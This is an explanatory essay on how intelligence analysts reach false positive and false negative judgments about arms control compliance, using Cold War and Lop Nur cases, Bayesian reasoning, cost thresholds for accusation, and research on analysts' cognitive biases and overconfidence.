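# Why intelligence analysts misjudge compliance with arms control and AI agreements

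## What is a compliance judgment, and how can it be false?

Arms control agreements limit or ban particular weapons and military activities. A compliance judgment is a government's conclusion about whether another party is keeping such an agreement. It combines facts about what that party did with an interpretation of the rule, and often with a view of what the party intended. Much of the factual evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which rely heavily on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection). Any international agreement to limit AI development would require the same kind of judgment.

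A compliance judgment can be false in two ways. A false positive is a finding of violation when there was none. A false negative is a finding of compliance, or no finding, when there was a violation. Both errors occurred with Iraq in little more than a decade. *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (Chayes, 2006) recounts that Iraq evaded international nuclear inspectors before 1991, and that in 2003 United Nations inspectors came closer to the truth about its weapons than US intelligence did.

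### The parts of a judgment

A charge such as "the Soviet Union violated the treaty" usually combines five claims: that something happened, that the Soviet Union did it, that the treaty forbids it, that Moscow meant to do it, and that it matters militarily. Evidence that settles one claim may have no bearing on another.

Sometimes the accuser misreads the event itself. According to Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, some people during the Cold War were too willing to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions and pipeline fires as attempts to blind satellites. A current dispute is also about what kind of event occurred. On June 22, 2020, a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said in February 2026 that there was "very little possibility" that it was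 anything but an explosion. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that independent experts did not immediately agree.

In other cases, everyone accepts the facts but it is unclear who is responsible for them. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up a missile called the SS-23. In 1990 the United States learned that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, none of them parties to the treaty, had SS-23s. Paula DeSutter, who headed the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, explained in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that the finding depended on whether the Soviet Union still "possessed" them. American officials collected documents on when Moscow had handed the missiles over. In 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration charged the Soviet Union with negotiating in bad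 faith because it had kept quiet about the missiles, but left open whether it still possessed them. A charge of illegal possession would have been false if the three allied armies truly owned the missiles, even though the missiles existed and the treaty banned the Soviet Union from having them.

A compliance judgment can also go wrong in how it interprets the rule. The Soviet Union openly deployed the SS-19 missile, which was a violation only under Washington's unilateral reading of a "heavy" missile in SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement. Ifft points out that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for one, a point the negotiators discussed explicitly. An analyst could therefore correctly identify test preparations in a satellite photograph without having found a violation.

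Intent is harder to observe than any of this. In 1975 it emerged that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. A foreign government that discovered the samples would have been right about the breach, but wrong to infer that the United States had decided to cheat. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reflects this distinction in its articles. A state can break Article III, on safeguards against diversion of nuclear material, by mistake, but breaking Article II, which bans making or acquiring a nuclear weapon, is necessarily deliberate. The U.S. State Department began sorting its findings on this basis in the 2005 edition of its compliance report to Congress.

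A compliance judgment also covers how serious a breach is. Ifft distinguishes between technical lapses (such as a missed deadline or incomplete data), violations that matter only because politicians and the press take them up, and violations that could alter a military balance. People who agree that a breach occurred can disagree about which kind it was. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, treat the violation as undisputed but record that America's allies doubted its seriousness.

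A finding of violation is false if the analyst is mistaken about the event, the actor or the rule. If the mistake is only about intent or weight, the finding is still literally true, though it may lead a government to the wrong response. *Technology and politics*, a Cold War study of verification from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has a category for apparent violations that come from missing or misread information. Its possible examples were the superpowers' charges about the size of each other's underground tests and the American charge that the Soviet Union or its allies had used a toxin weapon known as yellow rain. The study cautions, however, that nobody can ever state categorically that no violation took place.

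### Who monitors, who judges and who accuses

Arms control specialists distinguish "monitoring", which is gathering data, from "verification", which is judging at the political level whether a party is meeting its obligation. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Woolf (2011) describes how analysts sort, compare and combine the data, and political leaders then decide whether the findings amount to a violation. She calls this decision "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because both the treaty's wording and the analysts' findings usually leave some doubt.

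In the United States, the intelligence agencies supply the evidence, and the State Department leads on law and policy. The department writes a yearly report to Congress with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, after consulting the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to DeSutter's account in The Foreign Service Journal, officials state the issue, list the obligations, describe the suspect actions and weigh those actions against the obligations. If either the data or the obligations are unclear, they attach a caveat such as "likely violation". A reader cannot tell from the caveat alone whether the officials doubted the facts or the law.

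International inspectorates separate collecting data from judging compliance more sharply. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons collect the data, and the member governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors or the chemical weapons body's Executive Council draw the conclusion. Ifft notes that under the bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow, an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because that judgment might need information beyond what the team saw on site. He also cautions that international bodies may know enough to declare non-compliance but should hesitate to certify compliance, since their inspectors may have missed the right building or arrived on the wrong day.

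Governments decide separately whether to make a compliance judgment public. The Obama administration raised its concerns about a Russian missile with Moscow in meetings from 2013 onward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States released the missile's Russian designator only in late 2017. In 2019 the State Department expressed "concerns" about Chinese nuclear testing but did not make a finding. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct American accusation of its kind. Such a shift could reflect better evidence or a change in what the government wanted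 to do with the evidence it already had.

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" for a determination and "compliance concern" for a middle category, in which officials have reason to suspect a breach but factual or legal doubt has kept them from deciding. Because a concern is not a finding of breach, raising one about an innocent state is not strictly a false positive. Raising only a concern about a guilty state is still a false negative, though a much milder one than raising no concern at all.

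### Probability and confidence

An analyst reporting on the facts needs to convey both how probable a claim is and how good the basis for that estimate is. These are separate, since anyone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive governing US intelligence analysis, analysts express probability on a seven-step scale from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%), with "likely" covering 55 to 80%. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's grasp of the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

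Still, likelihood and confidence are not independent. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write, with moderate confidence, that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia. It makes no sense to write, with low confidence, that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because weak sources cannot support near-certainty. The paper also found that agencies had agreed on three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. All of the agencies gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but only some considered the potential for deception, which may be the main concern in a compliance case.

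Words alone convey either quantity poorly. Dhami (2018) notes that different people use the same phrase for different degrees of uncertainty. Yeaw's "very little possibility" is not a term on the official scale, and one listener might take it to mean 1% and another 15%.

### What a signal is worth

The probability of a violation depends on both the base rate and the evidence in the case at hand. The base rate is how common violations are among comparable cases, and it sets the odds of a violation before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of a violation after considering the evidence.

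Suppose that 5% of comparable cases are violations, and that some signal, say a suspicious tremor or an unexplained shipment, appears in 80% of violations and 10% of innocent cases. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. In 1,000 such cases the numbers fall out like this:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No signal | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

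Of the 135 cases with a signal, 40 are violations, so the signal raises the probability of a violation from 5% to about 30%. In odds, 1 to 19 becomes 8 to 19. Without the signal, the probability falls to 10 in 865, or about 1%. The 30% figure is far lower than many people expect from a signal that catches four violators in five. Innocent cases outnumber violations nineteen to one, so a tenth of the innocent cases (95) is more than four-fifths of the violations (40).

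Violators hide things, so the absence of a signal can be weak evidence of compliance. If concealment cut the signal's appearance to 20% of violations, its absence would lower the probability of a violation only from 5% to about 4.5%. When officials assess whether they could verify a proposed treaty, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of State to assume that the other side could use every method of concealment the treaty does not expressly prohibit.

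People disagree most about the base rate of violations. Chayes writes that there were few violations of the bilateral Cold War agreements, and a later edition of the U.S. State Department report found that most participating nations were keeping their commitments. Koch and her colleagues hold that agreements never violated in the past century are "rare indeed", though they concede that all four of their own cases are violations. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because a treaty with 190 parties and one cheat counts as violated even though more than 99% of its members are complying. An analyst asking about one state and one provision needs something closer to the share of members that comply, adjusted for the kind of state. Koch and her colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments, and governments forced into an agreement, break their obligations more often.

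None of these counts includes undiscovered violations, so the true base rate is uncertain. This matters because, with the same signal, the final probability of a violation is about 7% if the base rate is 1% and about 67% if it is 20%.

### When to accuse

A probability of 30% does not settle whether to make a charge. That depends on what each kind of error would cost. Let p be the probability of a violation once all the evidence is in, C1 the cost of a false accusation and C2 the cost of a missed violation. Accusing carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and staying silent carries an expected cost of p × C2. Accusing is the cheaper course when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

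p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed violation is four times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold is 20%, so an accusation is justified in the 30% case. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and an accusation is not justified. Two officials who agree on the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to accuse because they weigh the errors differently.

The harm from a wrong judgment varies with the agreement. According to Woolf, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Where it has that time, missing a small breach this year does little harm, but missing a hidden bomb programme is much more serious. A false charge may wreck a useful treaty or the accuser's credibility, and at the extreme it may help to start a war.

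The formula simplifies by allowing only two choices and assuming that correct decisions do no harm. Governments can also ask for an explanation in private, or list a concern and keep collecting intelligence. A mistake does less harm at these steps, so the threshold for taking them should be lower. Congress in effect set a very low threshold for listing concerns when it required the State Department to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance.

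Whether to accuse also depends on how confident the analysts are in their estimate. Suppose they are unsure how often the signal appears in innocent cases. If the true figure is 3% rather than 10%, the probability of a violation is about 58%. If it is 20%, the probability is about 17%, and a government with a 20% threshold should not make an accusation. When the estimate could change that much, the government has reason to look for more evidence before accusing anyone, if there is time.

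The government with the 20% threshold makes an accusation in all 135 cases in which the signal appears, and it is wrong in 95 of them. If a false accusation does one unit of harm and a miss does four, its errors do 95 units of harm, compared with 160 if it had never accused anyone. The policy is therefore reasonable even though most of its findings are false. An inquiry that later examined one of the 95 cases would find that the government had accused an innocent state, which is not enough to prove bias.

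To prove a misjudgment, the inquiry would have to examine how the analysts arrived at their probability. They might have ignored the base rate, or overrated the signal because it fitted what they already believed. They might also have raised the estimate because missing a violation would be so dangerous. The threshold already allows for that danger, so raising the estimate counts it twice, an error that is easy to mistake for prudence.

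## Which habits of mind mislead analysts?

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that major intelligence failures usually happen because analysts discount or misread information they already have, not because they have too little. His central claim, which draws on laboratory experiments, is that people's expectations shape what they see more than their wishes do. If he is right, even an honest, hardworking analyst who does not care whether a foreign government is cheating can be biased about it.

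The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier applied similar ideas to governments in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). Two of his hypotheses, as summarized in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, are that states are slow to absorb facts that clash with their leaders' beliefs, and that they overestimate how centralized and coordinated other states' behaviour is.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Heuer describes an experiment in which psychologists projected blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with a very blurred picture needed a sharper image to recognize the object than those who started with a clearer one. Heuer argues that they had formed a guess early and fitted each new detail to it. Intelligence analysts usually start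 with a blurred picture too, because they know little about a suspect site when they begin following it. New information then arrives in small pieces, and no single piece may be enough to overturn the first impression.

Small misreadings add up when analysts interpret each report as support for what they already believe. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a facility is breaking a treaty, and another thinks the chance is 40%. Both then receive five reports that are equally probable with or without a violation (a likelihood ratio of 1), so neither should change their estimate. If the first analyst treats each report as twice as probable under a violation, and the second treats each as twice as probable under compliance, the first ends at 98% and the second at 2%. The first analyst has moved towards a false positive and the second towards a false negative, both through the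 same habit.

People also count the cases that fit a belief and neglect the rest. In another experiment in Heuer's book, nurses looked through 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to an illness. In one run, 25 patients had both, and 18 of 19 participants saw at least a weak relationship. There was none, because the symptom was just as common among patients without the illness. None of the 86 participants across the runs understood that they needed all four counts: symptom with illness, symptom alone, illness alone, and neither. An analyst makes the same mistake by remembering the violations that began with an odd shipment and forgetting the odd shipments that were not followed by a violation.

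*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay by Davis, who worked at the CIA for half a century as an analyst, manager and teacher. One of its cases began with a reassuring belief, the CIA analysts' view in 1973 that Egypt would not attack Israel until it had rebuilt its air force. Their supervisor later recalled that they had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened they waited for "Y", then for "Z", and by the time they saw Z the war had begun. Davis adds that the deepest specialists are often the slowest to accept an exceptional event, because they have the most to unlearn. The chairman of the warning committee was alarmed two weeks in a row but deferred to the Middle East experts both times.

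Jervis thought suspicion was the more common starting belief. According to notes on his work at adambrown.info, he held that states are more likely to overestimate than underestimate each other's hostility, and that they infer threats from actions a neutral observer would consider partly cooperative. But this is only a tendency. Britain knew that expansionist states existed but did not think Hitler led one, according to the same site's notes on the 1968 article.

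### Mirror imaging

Mirror imaging is the assumption that another government reasons and acts as one's own would. Heuer recalls that in 1977 US agencies had evidence of what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many people in the agencies dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy against which South Africa could effectively use a nuclear weapon. Heuer finds the same mind-set in the failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests. In compliance work, this reasoning leads to false negatives, because analysts who see no sense in cheating conclude that the other government is probably not cheating.

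Mirror imaging can also produce false positives. An American official may think that an innocent government would give inspectors full access to clear itself, and so take a refusal as a sign of guilt. Davis writes that Saddam Hussein was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons in 2002 because he feared what Iran would do if it knew he had none.

Davis thinks the charge of mirror imaging is often too crude. Many of the analysts who misjudged Nikita Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had spent years studying how Soviet leaders thought, and they fell back on their own logic only where their knowledge ran out. The CIA eventually learned that Khrushchev had thought it less risky to send nuclear weapons to Cuba despite American warnings than to refuse his military's demand to narrow the American nuclear lead. Specialist knowledge therefore reduces mirror imaging, but it may fail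 when a leader's calculation is unusual.

### Coherent stories and hidden plans

Heuer compares the analyst to a historian, who usually has one case to study and looks for an account that ties the fragments together. A coherent account feels true, so analysts overrate evidence that is consistent but thin. Suppose three reports describe illegal work at a plant, and each is three times as probable if there is a violation as if there is not. If the reports are independent, together they are 27 times as probable under a violation, which raises a 5% probability of a violation to 59%. If all three repeat one informant, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 14%.

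A good story also makes it hard to notice how many separate claims it depends on. To charge a violation correctly, an analyst must be right about what happened, who did it and whether the rule forbids it. If each judgment has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the charge has only a 51% chance of being correct. Heuer warns that people often treat information as certain when they are only 70% or 80% sure of it.

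Deliberate cheating often explains the facts more coherently than a combination of clerical error, a faulty instrument and coincidence, so analysts who prefer coherent explanations tend towards false positives. But in 1973 the coherent explanation was that Egypt's leader would not start a war he expected to lose, which made analysts more likely to miss the coming attack.

Analysts may also read accident or disorder as design. During the Second World War, Londoners devised explanations for the pattern of German bombing and sometimes chose where to live based on them, but a later examination found that the bombs had fallen almost at random. Many government actions likewise result from blunders, misapplied orders or bargaining between departments, but the documents that would reveal this seldom appear until years later. Meanwhile, Heuer argues, observers interpret inconsistent behaviour as duplicity.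 They also tend to attribute another government's actions to its character and their own government's actions to circumstances.

Analysts who overestimate central control can also miss a violation. An analyst who believes that a leader wants to comply and that all subordinates obey will take signs of forbidden work at a military laboratory for reporting errors.

### Missing evidence

A state that cheats competently hides the evidence, so an analyst who already suspects cheating can treat an absence of evidence as proof of concealment. But compliant states produce no evidence of cheating either, so finding none is normally slight evidence against a violation. Heuer, however, advises analysts to ask whether an absence of information is normal or is itself a sign of unusual activity. A military unit that abruptly stops using its radios might be such a sign.

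Heuer worried more about the opposite mistake, forgetting that anything is missing. In an experiment he cites, researchers gave car mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how many of 100 failures each would cause. For some of the mechanics, they removed three of the diagram's main branches. Those mechanics should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "other problems", but they moved only half. Non-mechanics did worse. An analyst who has photographs of only five of six suspect buildings can likewise miss a violation by judging only those five.

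### Worst-case assumptions and the missile gap

Analysts who make worst-case assumptions fill gaps in the evidence with the most threatening possibility. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union building intercontinental ballistic missiles faster than the United States. No treaty limited these missiles, so nobody was judging compliance, but intelligence agencies were trying to count weapons in a closed country, as they would have to do to monitor such a treaty. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy, limited collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet missile tests.

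The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how estimates of Soviet long-range missiles changed. US intelligence agencies made their highest estimate in December 1957, soon after the launch of Sputnik, when they were estimating how many missiles the Soviet Union could have. In February 1960 they first estimated how many it would probably have. They cut the number sharply in September 1961, in a National Intelligence Estimate (their formal joint judgment) titled *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A 1963 estimate, since published by the State Department, put the total deployment of the first-generation missile at four launchers.

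| Date of estimate | Period covered | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles (possible) |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 launchers (probable) |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| 1963 | All first-generation deployment | 4 launchers |

The agencies did not expect the second-generation missile to be ready until the second half of 1962. The best figure for the force in 1961 is therefore the four first-generation launchers, excluding launchers at the test range. The February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

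The estimators reasoned that the Soviet Union might have deployed ICBMs even though they had no firm evidence of it. This was reasonable, since the United States could not effectively monitor most of the places where missiles might be. But they mistakenly assumed a large, steady build-up, because Soviet industry seemed capable of one and ICBMs seemed so valuable to Soviet strategy. They later concluded that in about 1958 Moscow had decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and press on with a better one. In April 1960 an interagency working group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site, but the official estimate was still largely unchanged at the presidential election that November.

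Fear was at least part of the reason the agencies gave missile numbers at all. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the estimates, wrote in a draft note of February 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States had no answer to. The seriousness of a threat is a good reason to prepare for it, but it does not make any particular number of missiles more likely.

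*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) reports that the CIA had estimated 150 Soviet missiles on launchers for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy had estimated 50 and the Air Force 200. The CIA had therefore not simply chosen the most frightening figure. All three estimates were far too high, which suggests that the agencies shared an assumption about Soviet plans. Better evidence, including satellite photographs, corrected most of the error. In September 1961 the agencies predicted 75 to 125 operational launchers for mid-1963, and in October 1963 they put the number at 105 to 120. The Air Force's intelligence chief had dissented from the 1961 prediction, expecting about 250.

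Worst-case assumptions lead to false positives more consistently than the other habits do. But they could cause a false negative if an official most feared a treaty's collapse and so filled each gap in the evidence with an innocent explanation.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence means being more certain of judgments than their accuracy warrants. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) presents the largest public body of evidence on overconfidence among national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending one of four military colleges and schools in North America and Europe. Nearly three-quarters were serving military officers and the rest were civilians. Each person estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for a total of 63,130 assessments. A few statements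 were forecasts, but most concerned current facts, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

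Friedman also calculated a Brier score for each official, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But their excess certainty offset the benefit of that knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had given every answer with less certainty.

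Overconfidence can cause both false accusations and missed violations. Suppose an official considers a false accusation twice as harmful as a missed violation, and so should accuse only if the chance of a violation is above 67%. The official is 90% sure and accuses, but if such judgments are right 57% of the time, the accusation is not justified. Suppose another official has a threshold of 20% and stays silent after putting the chance of a violation at 10%. In Friedman's data, statements rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, so an accusation would be justified.

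Friedman reports a bias towards "false positives", by which he means a tendency to believe false statements on any subject, a broader meaning than arms control specialists would give the term. He gave randomly chosen officials opposite versions of the same question. Some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions the totals averaged 110%, and 244 of them exceeded 100%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with what they are asked to consider.

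This bias leads analysts to overrate whichever possibility the question names. They would lean towards a violation if asked "How likely is it that they are violating the treaty?" and towards compliance if asked "How likely is it that they are complying?" Compliance reviews usually start from a suspected breach, so the bias probably leads to more false accusations. The effect is modest, however, since an excess of 10 points across two questions averages 5 points on each.

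Friedman also tested a remedy. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation. It told them that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials who read it averaged a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not. About 91% of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers. The improvement was large for such brief training, but the group that received it still did worse than people who answered 50% to everything. Each official took the survey only once, so Friedman could not tell whether the benefit lasted.

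Quiz questions are an imperfect substitute for compliance cases. The officials answered alone and quickly, on subjects they might never have studied, without a file of evidence or colleagues to review their work. Most were military officers, who are more like the readers of a compliance judgment than the specialists who write it. Friedman accepts that he measured intuition, but argues that first impressions anchor later analysis and that senior officials often decide without much analysis at all. He also summarizes studies of real intelligence judgments, whose results vary more. A Canadian intelligence unit's 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident. The judgments closest to compliance work, 199 about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Friedman's survey is good evidence about officials' initial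 judgments, but it cannot show how wrong a reviewed finding is likely to be.

### Do analysts deserve this reputation?

Some psychologists think the literature overstates bias among intelligence analysts, and they have tested the claim in two experiments. In the first, 161 staff and students at a British university read about two competing hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence, each labelled as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The psychologists designed one task so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and people who took account of contrary evidence would choose the other. About 57% chose as if they had counted only the supporting evidence. Most people avoided this error when they saw a grid with the hypotheses in rows, but most made it when the hypotheses were in columns (the layout used in a technique called Analysis of Competing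 Hypotheses) or when they read plain text.

In the second experiment, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets did much better. About 66% weighed the evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. In another pair of tasks, the psychologists varied the credibility of the evidence, and 83% of the participants changed their conclusion as they should have. These results are evidence against the idea that analysts habitually ignore information that contradicts their hypotheses, though the sample was small and included trainees.

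The Dutch participants were less careful with probabilities. About 68% gave the two competing hypotheses chances that added up to more than 100%, much as Friedman's officials did. Other groups of analysts have mostly given totals below 100%, so exceeding 100% may not be typical of analysts in general.

The experiments are a limited test of confirmation bias because the psychologists had already labelled each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent. Participants did not have to find or interpret evidence themselves. In a compliance case, analysts must decide for themselves whether a tremor is consistent with a nuclear explosion, and an analyst who weighs labelled evidence fairly may still get that decision wrong.

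## How do unclear rules and odd measurements become charges of cheating?

Even unbiased analysts would make false charges if a treaty's wording were ambiguous or their instruments gave consistently wrong readings. American officials faced both problems when they judged Soviet compliance, and both have recurred in the dispute over China's Lop Nur test site.

### Whose missiles were they?

The INF Treaty required each party to eliminate all "its" intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. The word "its" was clear for most missiles, including the 1,846 that the Soviet Union declared and destroyed, 239 of them SS-23s. It was less clear for the SS-23s in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which the Soviet Union did not declare. Hafemeister (2005) puts their number at 72 in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

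Missiles that the three allies owned were arguably not "its" missiles. American officials responded by inferring from several articles that a party could not give any missiles away after signing the treaty, because it had to destroy all its missiles and could not make new ones for any purpose. The Soviet Union said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force in June 1988, about six months after the signing. A handover between those dates would have fitted the Soviet statement and still broken the treaty under the American reading.

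American negotiators could have removed the doubt by asking about missiles shared with allies. Hafemeister, who worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 1990 to 1992, writes that they did not ask, partly to avoid discussing West Germany's Pershing I missiles. West Germany owned these missiles but controlled them jointly with the United States, and it later destroyed them. The omission therefore suited both superpowers. The Pershings do not fully excuse Moscow, because they were public knowledge, while the SS-23s in Eastern Europe were kept secret. That secrecy is better evidence of bad faith than anything in the treaty's wording.

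In September 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration added the narrower charge that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty's elimination rules by failing to destroy re-entry vehicles (the parts of a missile that carry the warheads) from its arrangements with its allies.

The government's reporting on the INF Treaty also made the Soviet record look worse than it was. The Senate had asked it to compare violations with acts of compliance. By Hafemeister's count, the 1993 report gave about four pages to violations and a fifth of a page to compliance. The violations included two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed, and launchers parked briefly outside two destruction sites. Hafemeister had worked for the committee that requested the comparison, so he is not a neutral judge of the report. But anyone who reads about six small breaches and not about the 1,846 destroyed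 missiles will overestimate how often the Soviets cheated.

The charge about the Krasnoyarsk radar held up much better, largely because satellites could photograph what the rule covered. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, which made them hard to use for guiding a nationwide defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood deep inside Siberia and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, so analysts still had to judge its purpose. But it looked like the early-warning radars on the Soviet border, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. Hafemeister calls the breach clear-cut, though he thinks the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

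### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits any nuclear explosion but does not define one. This matters for experiments in which weapons laboratories squeeze a small amount of nuclear material with chemical explosives. If each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one more atom to split, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. If it causes more than one, the reaction is supercritical and grows. The United States reads the treaty as a "zero-yield" ban, which permits subcritical experiments and forbids supercritical ones. Under this reading, the treaty forbids hydronuclear experiments, which are only slightly supercritical and may release less energy from the nuclear reaction than from the chemical explosive.

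Specialists disagree about how settled the zero-yield reading of the nuclear test ban is. According to the Arms Control Association, all the negotiating parties understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that governments have never agreed on a definition, and that zero yield is in practice more a political distinction than a technical one. Both accounts can be true if the negotiators shared an understanding but chose not to write it down. In that case, a government that later exceeds the limit can deny that it was ever agreed.

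An accuser can also be vague when a rule is unwritten. In 2019 the U.S. State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. "Tests" suggests something forbidden and "experiments" something that may be allowed, so the sentence could be true whether or not China had broken the rule.

A laboratory can also break the zero-yield rule by accident. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recall Coulomb-C, an American safety test in 1957. It unexpectedly exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site. A similar accident at Lop Nur would have broken the rule without any decision to cheat.

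### Measuring a 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 avoided the problem of definition by banning underground weapons tests of more than 150 kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The US Senate had not approved the treaty by the late 1980s, but the American and Soviet governments both said they were observing the limit. International law also forbids a country that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose while ratification is pending. To check Soviet compliance, American analysts had to measure the size of explosions from thousands of kilometres away.

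Analysts estimated the yield of underground explosions from their seismic magnitude. An explosion sends out compression waves, called P waves, which seismometers record around the world. Analysts measure the height of the first waves, correct for distance and take the logarithm, so each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times as high. Single stations can differ by a whole unit for the same explosion, so analysts average many of them. They then convert the magnitude into a yield using a curve fitted to explosions of known size.

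The explosions of known size were mostly American, so the curve fit Nevada's geology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains why it did not work for the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, and it transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces larger waves at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

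The National Academies' *Seismic Magnitudes and Source Strengths* gives a curve for each site, based on yields that became known after the Cold War. Here m is the magnitude, W is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: m = 0.86 log W + 3.87

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 0.77 log W + 4.45

For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada curve gives log W = (6.1 − 3.87) / 0.86 = 2.59, or a yield of about 390 kilotons. The Kazakh curve gives log W = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.77 = 2.14, or about 140 kilotons. Using the Nevada curve by mistake therefore makes a lawful test appear to be more than two and a half times the limit. A Soviet test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would have looked like one of about 420 kilotons.

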